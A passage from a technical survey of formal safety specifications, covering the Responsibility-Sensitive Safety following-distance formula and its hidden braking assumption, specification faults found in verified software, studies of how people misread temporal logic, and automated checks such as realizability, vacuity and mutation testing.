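Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at 9 metres per second squared, while the front car is travelling at 20 and brakes at 4. With no response delay, the rear car needs 30²/(2 × 9) = 50 metres to stop and the front car needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero.

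| Time | Rear car's speed | Front car's speed | Distance the rear car has gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 0 m |
| 1 s | 21 m/s | 16 m/s | 7.5 m |
| 2 s | 12 m/s | 12 m/s | 10 m |
| 3 s | 3 m/s | 8 m/s | 7.5 m |
| 5 s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m |

The rear car gains 10 metres on the front car in the first two seconds, so they crash if they start less than 10 metres apart. If they start 5 metres apart, they collide after about 0.6 seconds, with the rear car going 7 metres per second faster than the front car.

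Koopman and colleagues add a second distance for cases in which the rear car can brake harder than the front car and is still faster when the response time ends. If u is the closing speed at that moment, the second distance simplifies to

d_mid = (v_r − v_f)·ρ + ½·(a + b_f)·ρ² + u²/(2·(b_r − b_f)), with u = v_r − v_f + (a + b_f)·ρ.

The first two terms are the distance lost during the delay, and the third is the distance lost from then until the speeds are equal. The required gap is the larger of d_min and d_mid. In the example, d_mid is 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres, which is the correct value.

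The correction needs another condition, because d_mid is right only if the rear car would stop sooner than the front car. This is true in the table, where the rear car takes 3.3 seconds to stop and the front car takes 5. But if the front car is already stationary and the other figures stay the same, the rear car needs 50 metres, while d_mid is 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 metres. The result is too large because the formula still applies braking to the stopped car, as if it were rolling backwards.

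This mistake only makes a following car keep a longer gap than it needs. It could matter more in testing. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bound, without the delay, to judge whether braking could have prevented a simulated crash. As written, its bound could class some crashes as unavoidable by braking when braking could have prevented them.

### Did the original proof exclude this case?

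Mobileye's definition of a safe distance requires that the cars do not collide at all, so a gap of zero in the example is unsafe. The lemma that turns this definition into a formula sets no limit on how the two braking rates compare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state only in the proof that the rear car's braking rate, b_r, is less than the front car's, b_f, which excludes the example. With this restriction, once the two cars have the same speed, the front car slows faster and the gap keeps shrinking until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, so the proof checks only those two moments.

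The theorem is therefore correct, but an engineer who copies the formula without reading the proof could apply it where it fails.

The assumption is natural if the two rates are limits for all traffic. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an RSS software library, defines b_r as the minimum allowed braking and b_f as the maximum allowed, and a minimum is normally below a maximum. The order can reverse when engineers choose values for particular vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b_r for robotic cars because they can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. If such a car also lowers b_f because it is following a heavy lorry with weak brakes, b_r may exceed b_f.

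Later versions of RSS treat the assumption differently. *Vision Zero*, which extends RSS to gentler braking patterns, also defines a safe distance as one that lets both cars stop without colliding. But its formula still only subtracts one stopping distance from the other, and it does not say which car's braking rate must be higher. Hasuo lists the assumption beside the parameters and calls it "crucial" to the proof. Hasuo also describes b_r as the rear car's hardest comfortable braking, which will usually be gentler than an emergency stop by the car in front. Koopman and colleagues use the same symbol for the rear car's minimum braking capability, which could well be higher than the front car's. The abstract of *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* reports that RSS and models based on it do not cover cases where the rear car has stronger brakes, and proposes a method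 for calculating safe distances in those cases.

### The effect of one wrong braking figure

A formula that covers every case still needs correct numbers. Suppose both cars are doing 25 metres per second, the delay is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during it, and the front car can brake at 8. If the rear car can brake at 6, the required gap is

12.5 + 0.25 + 26²/(2 × 6) − 25²/(2 × 8) ≈ 30 metres.

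If the rear car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the third term doubles and the required gap becomes about 86 metres. If its software assumes 6 and keeps it 30 metres back, it will hit the almost stationary front car at about 18 metres per second, or 40 miles per hour. A monitor that also assumed 6 would have reported the distance as safe until the front car braked.

An error in the response time matters less in this example, because each extra tenth of a second adds only about 3.5 metres. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run outside the vehicle, where the total error could still be large enough to matter.

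Koopman and colleagues describe several reasons why the braking figure may be wrong. On a flat road, friction limits a car's braking to about μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is gravity. Braking at 6 metres per second squared needs a μ of about 0.6, and braking at 3 needs about 0.3. Worn tyres, overheated brakes or water on the discs can reduce braking further.

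**Slope** matters because gravity pulls a car downhill while it brakes. On a hill of angle θ, the most a car can slow down is

g·(μ·cos θ − sin θ).

On ice with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.1, a car cannot slow down while driving down a road that drops one metre for every ten metres travelled horizontally, so no following distance is long enough.

**Curves** reduce the grip available for braking. At 25 metres per second on a flat bend with a radius of 125 metres, a car needs v²/r = 5 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration to stay in its lane. If the tyres can provide 7.8 in total, √(7.8² − 5²) ≈ 6 is left for braking, compared with the full 7.8 on a straight road.

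The front car may also stop faster than expected, perhaps because it has unusually good tyres or hits a fallen boulder. A designer can allow for this by choosing a very large b_f, which in effect treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example above, this increases the gap from 30 metres to 69.

**Conditions that change during braking** are harder to allow for, because the formula uses a single braking rate for each car's whole stop. The front car may brake on cleared tyre tracks while the one behind brakes on ice beside them. Koopman and colleagues also describe a front car that slides through an icy valley, up the far side and back down into the car behind. A gap of a kilometre might allow for some of these cases, but other drivers would probably not accept it on a summer day.

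### Dividing the road into small operating conditions

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing it into "micro" domains, such as a flat, dry road or an icy hill, and working out a safe distance for each. The vehicle switches between these domains as conditions change. It can then follow more closely on a dry road, because it no longer has to leave enough room for ice.

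They calculated gaps for two cars at 25 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds. The table shows the gaps for a front car that can brake at 0.7 to 1.0 g. The last column adds a rough estimate of how many five-metre cars could use one lane at that spacing.

| Rear car's braking | Required gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 695 m | 130 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 g | 338 m | 260 |
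| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 100 m | 860 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 g | 70 m | 1,200 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 g | 52 m | 1,570 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 41 m | 1,980 |

Each gap is set for the worst combination in its range. A car that can brake at 0.9 g still has to keep the distance needed at 0.6 g, so wide ranges waste road space. Narrow ranges waste less, but each needs its own analysis and testing, and they help only if the car can tell which range it is in. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car might occasionally test its brakes to find out.

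Each domain's proof applies only if the car has selected the right domain. Koopman and colleagues accept this, and propose using probability to select the domain while keeping the proofs exact. For example, a car approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather would switch to the icy domain before it detected any ice. It has to switch early because the proofs assume that the car starts at a safe distance, and a car that is 41 metres behind another when it reaches ice is already far too close. The approaching car therefore has to drop back before the bridge, even though the road will often turn out to be dry.

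*VLM-CASE* (2026) calculates the rear car's braking from the reported friction, up to the mechanical limit of its brakes, instead of using fixed ranges. A vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, helps adapt the limits to the situation. The method also adds distance when the view ahead is poor. The gap can then change smoothly with conditions, but the guarantee depends on an accurate report of the road surface. If a wrong report made the car in the earlier example expect braking of 6 when only 3 was possible, its gap would still be 56 metres too short. The formula also subtracts the two stopping distances in the original way, so engineers would still need to check that the rear car never has the higher braking rate.

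### What computers have checked

Mobileye's researchers wrote their proof by hand. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the rules for distances along the road with KeYmaera X, a newer version of the theorem prover used on ACAS X. They proved that two cars that follow the rules will not collide, whether they are travelling in the same direction or towards each other. They also proved that the distances are the shortest possible, because with any smaller gap, some permitted behaviour leads to a crash.

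Both results for cars travelling in the same direction assume b_r < b_f, so the proof does not cover the case that Koopman and colleagues found. It also uses constant braking limits and leaves out tyre friction, which would make the equations of motion much harder to solve.

Strauss and Mitsch then proved that a translation from their models into Python preserves safety, assuming the computer's arithmetic is exact. The distance formula printed in their paper mistakenly omits the factor ρ² from its second term, giving ½·a. This makes the required gap too short for delays longer than a second. The file that the prover checked presumably has the right formula, but an engineer who copied the printed one into a monitor would copy the mistake.

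Strauss and Mitsch left the lateral rules, which govern how close cars may come side by side, for future work. They could treat driving forwards and reversing separately because a car must stop and change gear between the two, but a car drifting left can start drifting right while it keeps moving forwards. This omission matters when cars cut in or change lanes, because RSS treats a situation as dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short. If the required lateral distance were too small, a car might not respond to another one moving into its lane.

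Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, studied a manoeuvre in which a car changes lanes and stops on the hard shoulder. Their work, which also covers the Simplex switching logic, uses Event-B, a method for building a model in steps and proving that each step preserves the properties of the last. The model represents a lane change only by which lanes the car occupies and assumes that the other vehicles keep a constant speed. Standard RSS makes a much weaker assumption, since it allows the front car to brake hard at any moment.

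*Theory Safe_Distance*, a collection of proofs for the Isabelle theorem prover, contains a method for testing whether a quadratic equation has a solution within a given interval. The method can find mid-braking collisions, which happen before either car stops, because the gap between the cars is a quadratic function of time while both brake at constant rates.

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 applies safe-distance rules to new problems. *SanDRA* (2025) translates Germany's legal safe-distance requirement into temporal logic and uses it to check the decisions of a language model that drives a car. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses the RSS distance to space air taxis, and notes that the rule does not guarantee good traffic flow.

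## How often are formal specifications wrong, and do readers notice?

The RSS proof is correct, but an engineer can easily miss one of its assumptions, and a later paper misprints its formula. Several research groups have looked for mistakes like these in software that other people had proved correct. None of that software was a runtime monitor, but its developers also had to state exactly what a program must do and what it may assume. Other groups have tested whether people can read and write temporal logic.

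### Sixteen faults in three verified systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so that the service keeps running if one crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to program correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each with a machine-checked proof. They read the code, fed the systems duplicated messages and disk errors, and found 16 faults.

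| Location of the fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not forbid carrying out a repeated request twice |
| Unverified interface code | 11 | Verdi's assumed that a request always arrives in one piece |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the theorem prover had crashed |

They found no faults in the protocols themselves, although they spent more than eight months looking. They counted 12 protocol faults in one year of bug reports from four unverified systems. The systems are too different for a direct comparison, but the proofs seem to have worked for the parts they covered.

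The interface code connects the verified program to the network and the disk. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its interface code sent messages by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat them. A repeated message could make a server replace a new value with an old one. In Rushby's formula, this means that one of the assumptions A1 to An is false. There are therefore 2 specification errors if a specification includes only the required behaviour, and 13 if it also includes the assumptions.

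When a client gets no reply and sends its request again, the server should recognise the repeat and not carry it out a second time. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed a single request to a counter to leave it at any value. IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and did not consider it an error, because their definition of correctness did not cover repeated requests. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

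The other specification fault was in a test program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that anyone who can see a post announcing a photo can also see the photo. It checked for the post twice and never for the photo, so the test could not fail.

Neither fault made the existing systems misbehave. Verified code breaks a rule only if a programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the tools fail to catch it. A monitor generated from a formula lacks this second layer of protection because nobody writes its program separately.

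### A valid buffer with no memory

Specification errors also occur in industrial code. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote 169 small proofs, with specifications in C, for a C library that other AWS software relies on. Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting these proofs to other verification tools and found several errors in the specifications (*Verifying Verified Code*, 2021).

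One concerned the byte buffer, a data structure with three fields. *Buffer* is the address of a block of memory, *capacity* is the size of the block, and *len* is the number of bytes in use. The specification accepted a buffer as valid if it was completely empty, or if

capacity > 0, len ≤ capacity, and the first len bytes of the block are writable.

The last part should have required the first *capacity* bytes to be writable. Suppose len is 0, capacity is 16, and the address is null, meaning there is no block. The condition requires zero writable bytes, so this buffer satisfies it. A function that relied on the condition could then try to write 16 bytes into memory that does not exist.

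The error went unnoticed for at least two years. Unit tests did not reveal it because every correct buffer also meets the weaker condition. The original proofs did not reveal it either, because their other assumptions ensured that every buffer had memory. It was discovered when Priya and colleagues changed the environment model so that a request for memory could fail, as it can on a real computer. AWS then reviewed all its proofs of this type, and found and fixed many other problems.

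Another proof was meant to show that the library detects when the product of two numbers is too large for 64 bits, but its specification tested the sum instead. For 2⁶³ and 2, the product is too large but the sum is not. To reduce the running time, the engineers had restricted one input to zero or the largest possible number, and the wrong test happens to give the right answer for those two values. AWS corrected the test, but the proof then compared the verification tool's overflow check with itself, so it no longer checked any of the library's code.

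### CompCert's faults lay outside its proof

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave like their source code. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews the faults found in CompCert and in versions derived from it, none of which was in the verified parts.

A few errors were at the start of the process, where unverified code translates the C text into the form that the proof covers. When compiling one unusual program, the compiler confused two variables with the same name and gave an array three bytes instead of four. Most errors were at the end, where unverified code expands and prints the final processor instructions. For example, this code printed the inputs of one rarely used arithmetic instruction in the wrong order.

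Some of the faults were in the specification. Certain operations use processor registers as scratch space and overwrite their contents, but for several types of processor the specification did not list all the affected registers. Monniaux and Boulmé think that no compiled program was affected, because CompCert kept nothing in those registers that was needed later. But a developer could have added a common optimisation that did rely on them and proved it correct, and the compiler would then have produced wrong code.

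### Why these counts are not error rates

Priya and colleagues describe six specification faults in 169 proofs, or about one for every 28. This is not a reliable estimate of the rate elsewhere, or even in this library. AWS's own review later found more faults, and Priya and colleagues say they do not know what errors remain. A longer search or a different tool would have given a different number.

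The count also depends on what qualifies as an error and where researchers look. Fonseca and colleagues count one specification fault in IronFleet, while its developers count none. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) reports five weak specifications, or one per 241 lines of code, but it examined only places where a program still passed verification after being deliberately changed, which suggests that the specification is weak.

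These projects are also an unusual sample because their developers had the skill to complete a proof and made the code and proofs available for study. Fonseca et al. and Monniaux and Boulmé both warn against generalising from so few projects.

The rate for monitors could be higher. Trying to prove that code meets its specification exposes some errors in the specification, because the proof fails when the two don't match. Many monitor formulas are never checked this way. The studies also could not count hazards that nobody had thought of, since they mostly compared specifications with the code or with what the programmers evidently meant.

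### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Developers often check that a specification is right by having someone read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested how well this works for signal temporal logic. They first reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as easy for people to interpret. None had tested that claim on anyone but its own authors.

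They then recruited 62 adults, some from a general pool of volunteers and some from formal methods research groups. Each person saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved. Each case showed a starting position and an STL specification that limited what the blue team could do. Participants chose one of three answers:

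- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Participants earned money for each correct answer and a bonus for the highest score. On average, they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score about 33%, but because half of the specifications were valid, a person who approved all of them without reading them could expect to score 50%.

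The participants leaned towards approval. More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly and misjudged those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. For example, a player who fetches the flag and returns home satisfies the rule "eventually reach the flag, and eventually be at home". But a player who starts at home, walks to the flag and stays there also satisfies it, and does not win. For a safety rule, a bias towards approval is more dangerous than one towards rejection, because the reviewer's job is to find any permitted behaviour that causes harm.

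People more familiar with formal methods scored only modestly better. The correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28, where 1 would be perfect, and scores varied widely even among the 13 people who rated themselves as familiar. Those 13 were also highly confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Across all participants, confidence was slightly higher for correct answers, but the difference was too small for a reviewer's confidence to be a useful guide to which approvals to trust.

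Some participants saw the specification as a formula, some as indented English text and some as a decision tree, with the format changing from case to case. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The main difficulty seems to be working out everything that a rule permits, rather than reading unfamiliar symbols.

### Misreadings of "until" and a missing "always"

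In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied the errors people make with linear temporal logic. They first collected likely misconceptions from 90 students, then tested for them in three more groups. The table gives the share of wrong answers when people translated formulas into English and English into formulas.

| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
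| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them, for both researchers and students. Ambiguous questions may explain part of the gap. For instance, some students took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light must be off at first, a reasonable reading but not the intended one.

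Three common errors are easy to see on particular traces. The first two examples use coloured lights, as in the study. The third applies an error from the study to the car monitor, with its minimum distance of 10 metres.

| Formula | Trace | What people often expect | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| red U green | Red alone, then red and green together | Violated, because red should have gone off | Satisfied |
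| red U green | Red for ever, green never | Satisfied | Violated |
| ahead → (d ≥ d_min) | A vehicle ahead throughout, at 31, 20 and then 9 metres | Violated at the third reading | Satisfied at the first reading |

The formula "red U green" means that green eventually comes on and red stays on until then. Red may stay on or go off afterwards. Suppose an engineer writes "heater U fan" for a machine whose heater must switch off when its fan starts. If the heater stays on after the fan starts, a monitor for this formula will not raise an alarm.

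The second error was to think that "until" allows the second event never to happen. About half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud, made it at least once. The error matters when a tool analyses complete, infinite runs. But a monitor that only raises alarms would behave the same under either reading of "red until green", because as long as red stays on, green could still come on later.

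The third example is missing an "always", so the formula applies only to the first moment of the run. The monitor returns "true" after one reading and ignores everything that follows. This was the most common kind of error when people wrote formulas. In every round, at least one answer to each question left out an "always" somewhere.

### Would engineering teams do better?

These studies tested individuals on unfamiliar tasks that took minutes. An engineering team knows its system, can discuss a formula over weeks, and can run it on recorded data. A test on the 9-metre reading would expose the missing "always" at once. Greenman and colleagues note that their students usually had access to a tool that checks what formulas mean, but were asked to use it only to check the syntax. Participants in the game lost only a small payment if they approved a bad specification. Siu and colleagues do not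 apply their figures to people who validate real robots.

In other ways, the tests were easier than real work. The game's specifications contained at most 49 symbols, and participants knew all the rules of the game, including that the red players would never move. Someone reviewing a vehicle's rules also has to ask whether they cover every hazard and whether the assumptions about the road are true.

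Experience suggests that professionals make the same types of error, even if not at the same rates. Greenman and colleagues began their project after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL at a research talk, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed. In the AWS library, somebody wrote "and" instead of "or", so one check could never run. The mistake survived for at least two years, although the team's coverage report showed that the check had not run. Experts can miss such errors, but these cases are not enough to estimate how often they do.

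Experience may help more than a short course. Siu and colleagues cite Vinter's experiments with the specification language Z, in which years of practice predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. They suggest training people to look for ways to break a rule, as auditors do, and showing them example behaviours alongside each formula.

Two projects explore learning or specifying through examples. *Tempus fugit* (2026) is a game based on LTL in which the player's progress through a level adds steps to a trace. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method in which a person never has to read or write a formula. The software shows the person traces, asks whether each is acceptable, and works out a formula that fits the answers. This avoids misreadings of "until", but the person still has to judge each trace correctly. The paper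 leaves a study with human users and the problem of wrong answers to future work.

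## Which errors can be found by analysing the specification alone?

A program can easily find some errors that people overlook when they read a specification, because it can compare every pair of rules or try every combination of inputs. Engineers can run it before the system exists. The rules must be written in a formal language or translated into one first.

Engineers commonly use five checks: consistency, completeness, realizability, vacuity and mutation. A very small braking monitor will serve as the example for all of them. It measures d, the distance to the vehicle ahead, and starts with two rules:

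- If d is below 10 metres, brake.
- If d is above 10 metres, cruise.

### Conflicts and gaps between rules

Rules are inconsistent if they can require incompatible actions at the same moment. The simplest **consistency** check takes each pair of rules with incompatible actions and looks for a situation in which both conditions are true. The braking monitor passes, because d can't be below and above 10 metres at once. Suppose an engineer then adds a third rule to protect the car from behind: if a vehicle is less than 5 metres behind, cruise. With 8 metres in front and 3 behind, the monitor would now have to brake and cruise together. The tool can report this case, but the engineer has to decide which rule gives way. (Here the engineer drops the new one.)

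Checking rules in pairs can miss a conflict among three rules. For example, a specification might contain the rules "brake or steer if there is an obstacle ahead", "do not brake if a lorry is close behind" and "do not steer if a car is alongside". When the obstacle, the lorry and the car are all present, a driver can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

**Completeness**, in the sense used by Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson, means that the specification gives a response to every input. If the rules have conditions c1 to cn, they are complete when

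c1 ∨ c2 ∨ … ∨ cn

is true for every possible input, where ∨ means "or". A tool looks for an input that makes every condition false. For the braking monitor it finds exactly one, d = 10. This gap matters in practice, because a radar that reports tenths of a metre will sometimes report 10.0. Changing the first rule to "10 metres or less" closes it.

A complete set of rules can still be dangerous. For example, "brake at 1 metre or less, otherwise cruise" covers every distance but can brake too late to prevent a collision. A completeness check also covers only the inputs that the specification lists. If the specification assumes that the distance d is always a number, the check will not detect that a rule is missing for when the radar returns no reading.

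Heimdahl and Leveson applied both checks to early versions of the TCAS II specification. They found conditions under which the rules allowed the system to either raise or lower its sensitivity level, which sets how much airspace around the aircraft it protects. *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (Chan, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) found the same conflicts by another method and confirmed that a later draft no longer had them.

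In comparing the two methods, they also explain how false alarms arise. Heimdahl and Leveson's tool treated each condition as a separate true-or-false statement. For the braking monitor, such a tool would treat "below 10" and "above 10" as if both could be true at once, and would report a conflict that can't happen. The original tool also did not work out which situations the system could reach, so an engineer had to judge whether each reported conflict was real.

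### Model checking the TCAS II specification

A model checker tests whether a stated property holds in every state that a model can reach. If the property fails, the checker usually produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps leading to the failure. Chan and colleagues translated part of version 6.00 of the TCAS II specification, a draft from March 1993, into the input language of a model checker. Their model had about 10⁶⁵ possible states. The checker handled them in large sets instead of one by one, and each check took less than seven minutes on a workstation of the time.

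One property, taken from a TCAS II document, was that the system never tells pilots to descend faster when they are less than 1,450 feet above the ground. The specification violated it because one condition contained a typing error, ">" instead of "≤", which made the restriction last for only one step. The team had already noticed the wrong sign while translating the text by hand, and the model checker showed its consequence.

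Another property concerned the pilots' display. TCAS II shows an advisory, such as "Climb", together with a target vertical speed, and the two should agree. The model checker found a sequence in which they did not:

1. The system advises a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute.
2. It strengthens the advice to 2,500 feet per minute.
3. The situation changes and it reverses the advisory to "Climb", but the target is still a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute.

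As far as Chan and colleagues knew, nobody had noticed this behaviour before. They did not have access to later versions, so they could not tell whether it persisted.

Some counterexamples were false. In one, the other aircraft's advisory switched from a faster climb to a faster descent in a single step, which the full specification forbids. The team had left this restriction out when they simplified the other aircraft to keep the model small, and the counterexample disappeared when they added it. They regarded false counterexamples as partly useful because each exposed an unwritten dependence between two parts of the specification.

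The model did not include pilots or aircraft dynamics, so Chan and colleagues could not check whether two aircraft stay apart when their pilots follow the advisories. They also could not have found the later reversal failure, in which a crew did not follow the advisories. They also stress that model checking is useless to someone who doesn't know which properties to check.

*Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues, 1998) describes the analysis of a contractor's draft requirements for a military weapons control panel, which included six safety properties in precise prose. The researchers translated the requirements into formal tables, and an automatic check for missing cases, circular definitions and similar faults exposed numerous errors. A model checker then found that the required behaviour could violate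 one of the six properties and damage the weapon. The whole analysis took only slightly more than one person-week.

### Rules that no controller could satisfy

Rules can be consistent, because a vehicle could obey them on an empty road, and still be impossible to obey in traffic. A specification is **realizable** if some controller could satisfy it whatever the environment does within the stated assumptions. The check resembles an endless game in which the environment repeatedly chooses an input and the controller responds without knowing future inputs. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) defines realizability using "viable" states. A state is viable if, for every permitted input, the controller has a response that obeys the rules and leads to another viable state. The specification is realizable if at least one permitted starting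 state is viable.

Suppose the engineer gives the braking monitor a goal that d must never fall below 5 metres, and the environment model includes a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second squared. The car needs 25 metres to stop, but the second rule makes it cruise until the gap is 10 metres. No controller can obey the rules and meet the goal, so the check fails, revealing a real danger that the consistency and completeness checks missed. With a 10-metre threshold, the goal is achievable only at speeds below about 9 metres per second.

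The engineer could require the car to brake earlier, or add the assumption that it never exceeds 9 metres per second. Both changes make the specification realizable, but the second is safe only if something limits the car's speed to that. Another vehicle could also cut in 4 metres ahead, which no braking rule can prevent. The engineer would have to assume that this never happens or accept a weaker goal.

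Gacek and colleagues began their work after a classroom exercise went badly. Six teams of four graduate students wrote formal requirements for the parts of a microwave oven's control software, then used them to prove three safety requirements for the whole oven. Every team completed its proofs, but only one team's requirements could be implemented. Another team required the remaining time to fall while the oven was cooking, and to stay the same when the keypad was enabled and nobody was pressing a digit. These two rules conflict if the oven is cooking with its keypad enabled.

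The students' tool had a weak consistency check, which required only that all the rules could hold together in some situation. A specification could therefore pass if its rules all held while the oven wasn't cooking. In many cases, the proofs succeeded because the requirements were wrong. Gacek and colleagues warn that wanting to complete a proof can lead engineers to write requirements that nobody can implement.

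Professionals also write conflicting requirements. In *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015) formalised English requirements for a NASA aircraft model with four flight computers. One rule set a command's gain (its strength) to 0 when that command had failed, and another set it to 1 when the computer's data link had failed. If both failed, the gain had to be both 0 and 1. The engineers had missed this conflict, but the realizability check found it.

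Realizability is harder to check than consistency, especially when rules involve unbounded numbers. The fast method that Gacek and colleagues recommend can reject a realizable specification, because it also considers paths on which the controller makes a permitted but poor choice that leaves it with no valid next step. They found no such case in their own studies. On some specifications the search never finishes.

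### A pedestrian rule that never fires

The engineer now adds a rule about people: if a pedestrian is ahead, brake. In temporal logic this is

□ (pedestrian → brake).

The model of the road contains only vehicles, so "pedestrian" is never true, and the rule that the car must brake for pedestrians is **vacuously** true. A model checker will report that the rule holds, and would report the same for a car with no brakes.

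To detect this, the engineer can use the model checker to try to prove □ ¬pedestrian, meaning that there is never a pedestrian ahead. If the proof succeeds, the rule never applies. Another way is to replace "brake" with something impossible and run the check again. If the rule still holds, it holds whether or not the car brakes.

Leaving pedestrians out of the model also hides a conflict between two rules. If a pedestrian steps out when the nearest vehicle is 50 metres away, one rule requires the car to brake while another requires it to cruise. Once the engineer adds pedestrians, the model checker will find this case, and the engineer can restrict the cruising rule to times when nobody is ahead.

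Alarms need a similar check. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) recommends confirming that an alarm can eventually go off and that it isn't always on. This would catch the formula with the missing brackets, □ ahead → (d ≥ d_min), because its monitor can never raise an alarm. It would miss the formula that lacks an "always", because that monitor can still raise an alarm at the first reading. Chan and colleagues ran a related check on their model of TCAS II to make sure that the radio altimeter could always become valid or invalid again.

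Vacuity checks also found errors in Amazon's C library, but passing one proves little. A rule about pedestrians passes if the model contains a single pedestrian. If the model's pedestrians appear only at marked crossings, the rule passes without being tested on a person crossing elsewhere.

### Testing a specification with deliberate faults

A good specification should rule out bad programs. Mutation testing checks this by making a small change to a correct program and verifying the altered version, or mutant, against the same specification. The tool counts a mutant that fails verification as "killed". A mutant that passes may show that the specification is missing a requirement.

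Suppose the braking program brakes at 10 metres or less, or when a pedestrian is ahead, and otherwise cruises. The table shows four mutants checked against the uncorrected rules, in a model without pedestrians.

| Change to the program | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brake only below 9 metres | Killed | At 9.5 metres the rules require braking |
| Brake only below 10 metres | Survives | The rules say nothing about exactly 10 metres |
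| Do not brake for pedestrians | Survives | The model has no pedestrians |
| Brake at 10.04 metres or less | Survives | The radar reports tenths, so the car behaves as before |

The second and third mutants reveal the gap and the vacuous rule. The fourth reveals no error because it behaves exactly like the original program. Such "equivalent" mutants are the main drawback of the method, since a person usually has to identify them.

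Amaral and colleagues built the tool MutDafny for Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications beside their code and a verifier compares the two. MutDafny can make 40 kinds of change. Thirty, such as swapping "<" for "≤" or deleting a statement, came from mutation tools for other languages. For the other ten, the researchers looked through 1,475 likely bug fixes in public Dafny projects and reversed them, so that the tool would introduce mistakes that programmers really make.

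MutDafny produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs. The programs' specifications killed 76,517 of them, and 30,459 survived. The rest were invalid or took too long to verify. On average, a program's specification killed 82% of the mutants that gave a clear result.

The researchers then examined 284 survivors from 24 randomly chosen files by hand, which took one person eight hours. Of these mutants, 77 pointed to the five weak specifications that the tool found, 157 were equivalent to the original program, and 50 remained unclear. One weak specification, for inserting a value into a sorted tree, required the result to be a valid tree but not to contain the new value, so a program that did nothing would have passed. Other researchers had already reported three of the five weaknesses, which suggests that the tool finds real problems but that other methods can find them too.

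Amaral and colleagues also describe IronSpec, an earlier tool that changes the specification instead. It makes a requirement slightly stricter and verifies the unchanged program again. If the program still passes, the original requirement was weaker than what the program guarantees. IronSpec found two faults in 14 Dafny methods this way.

When a monitor is generated from a formula, an engineer has no separate program to change, but can still change the formula to test whether the recorded data covers boundary cases. If "below 10 metres" and "10 metres or less" give the same verdict on every recording, the recordings never include a reading of exactly 10 metres.

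### Structured English in NASA's FRET

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) helps engineers turn prose requirements into formulas that these checks can use. Engineers write each requirement in a restricted form of English called FRETISH, and FRET translates it into temporal logic. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) contrasts this with tools in which the user picks a pattern from a menu.

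A FRETISH sentence must name a component, include the word "shall" and give a response. It can also state a mode of operation, a condition, a probability and a timing. The braking rule could be written as "whenever distance <= 10 Car shall immediately satisfy braking", which becomes □ (d ≤ 10 → braking).

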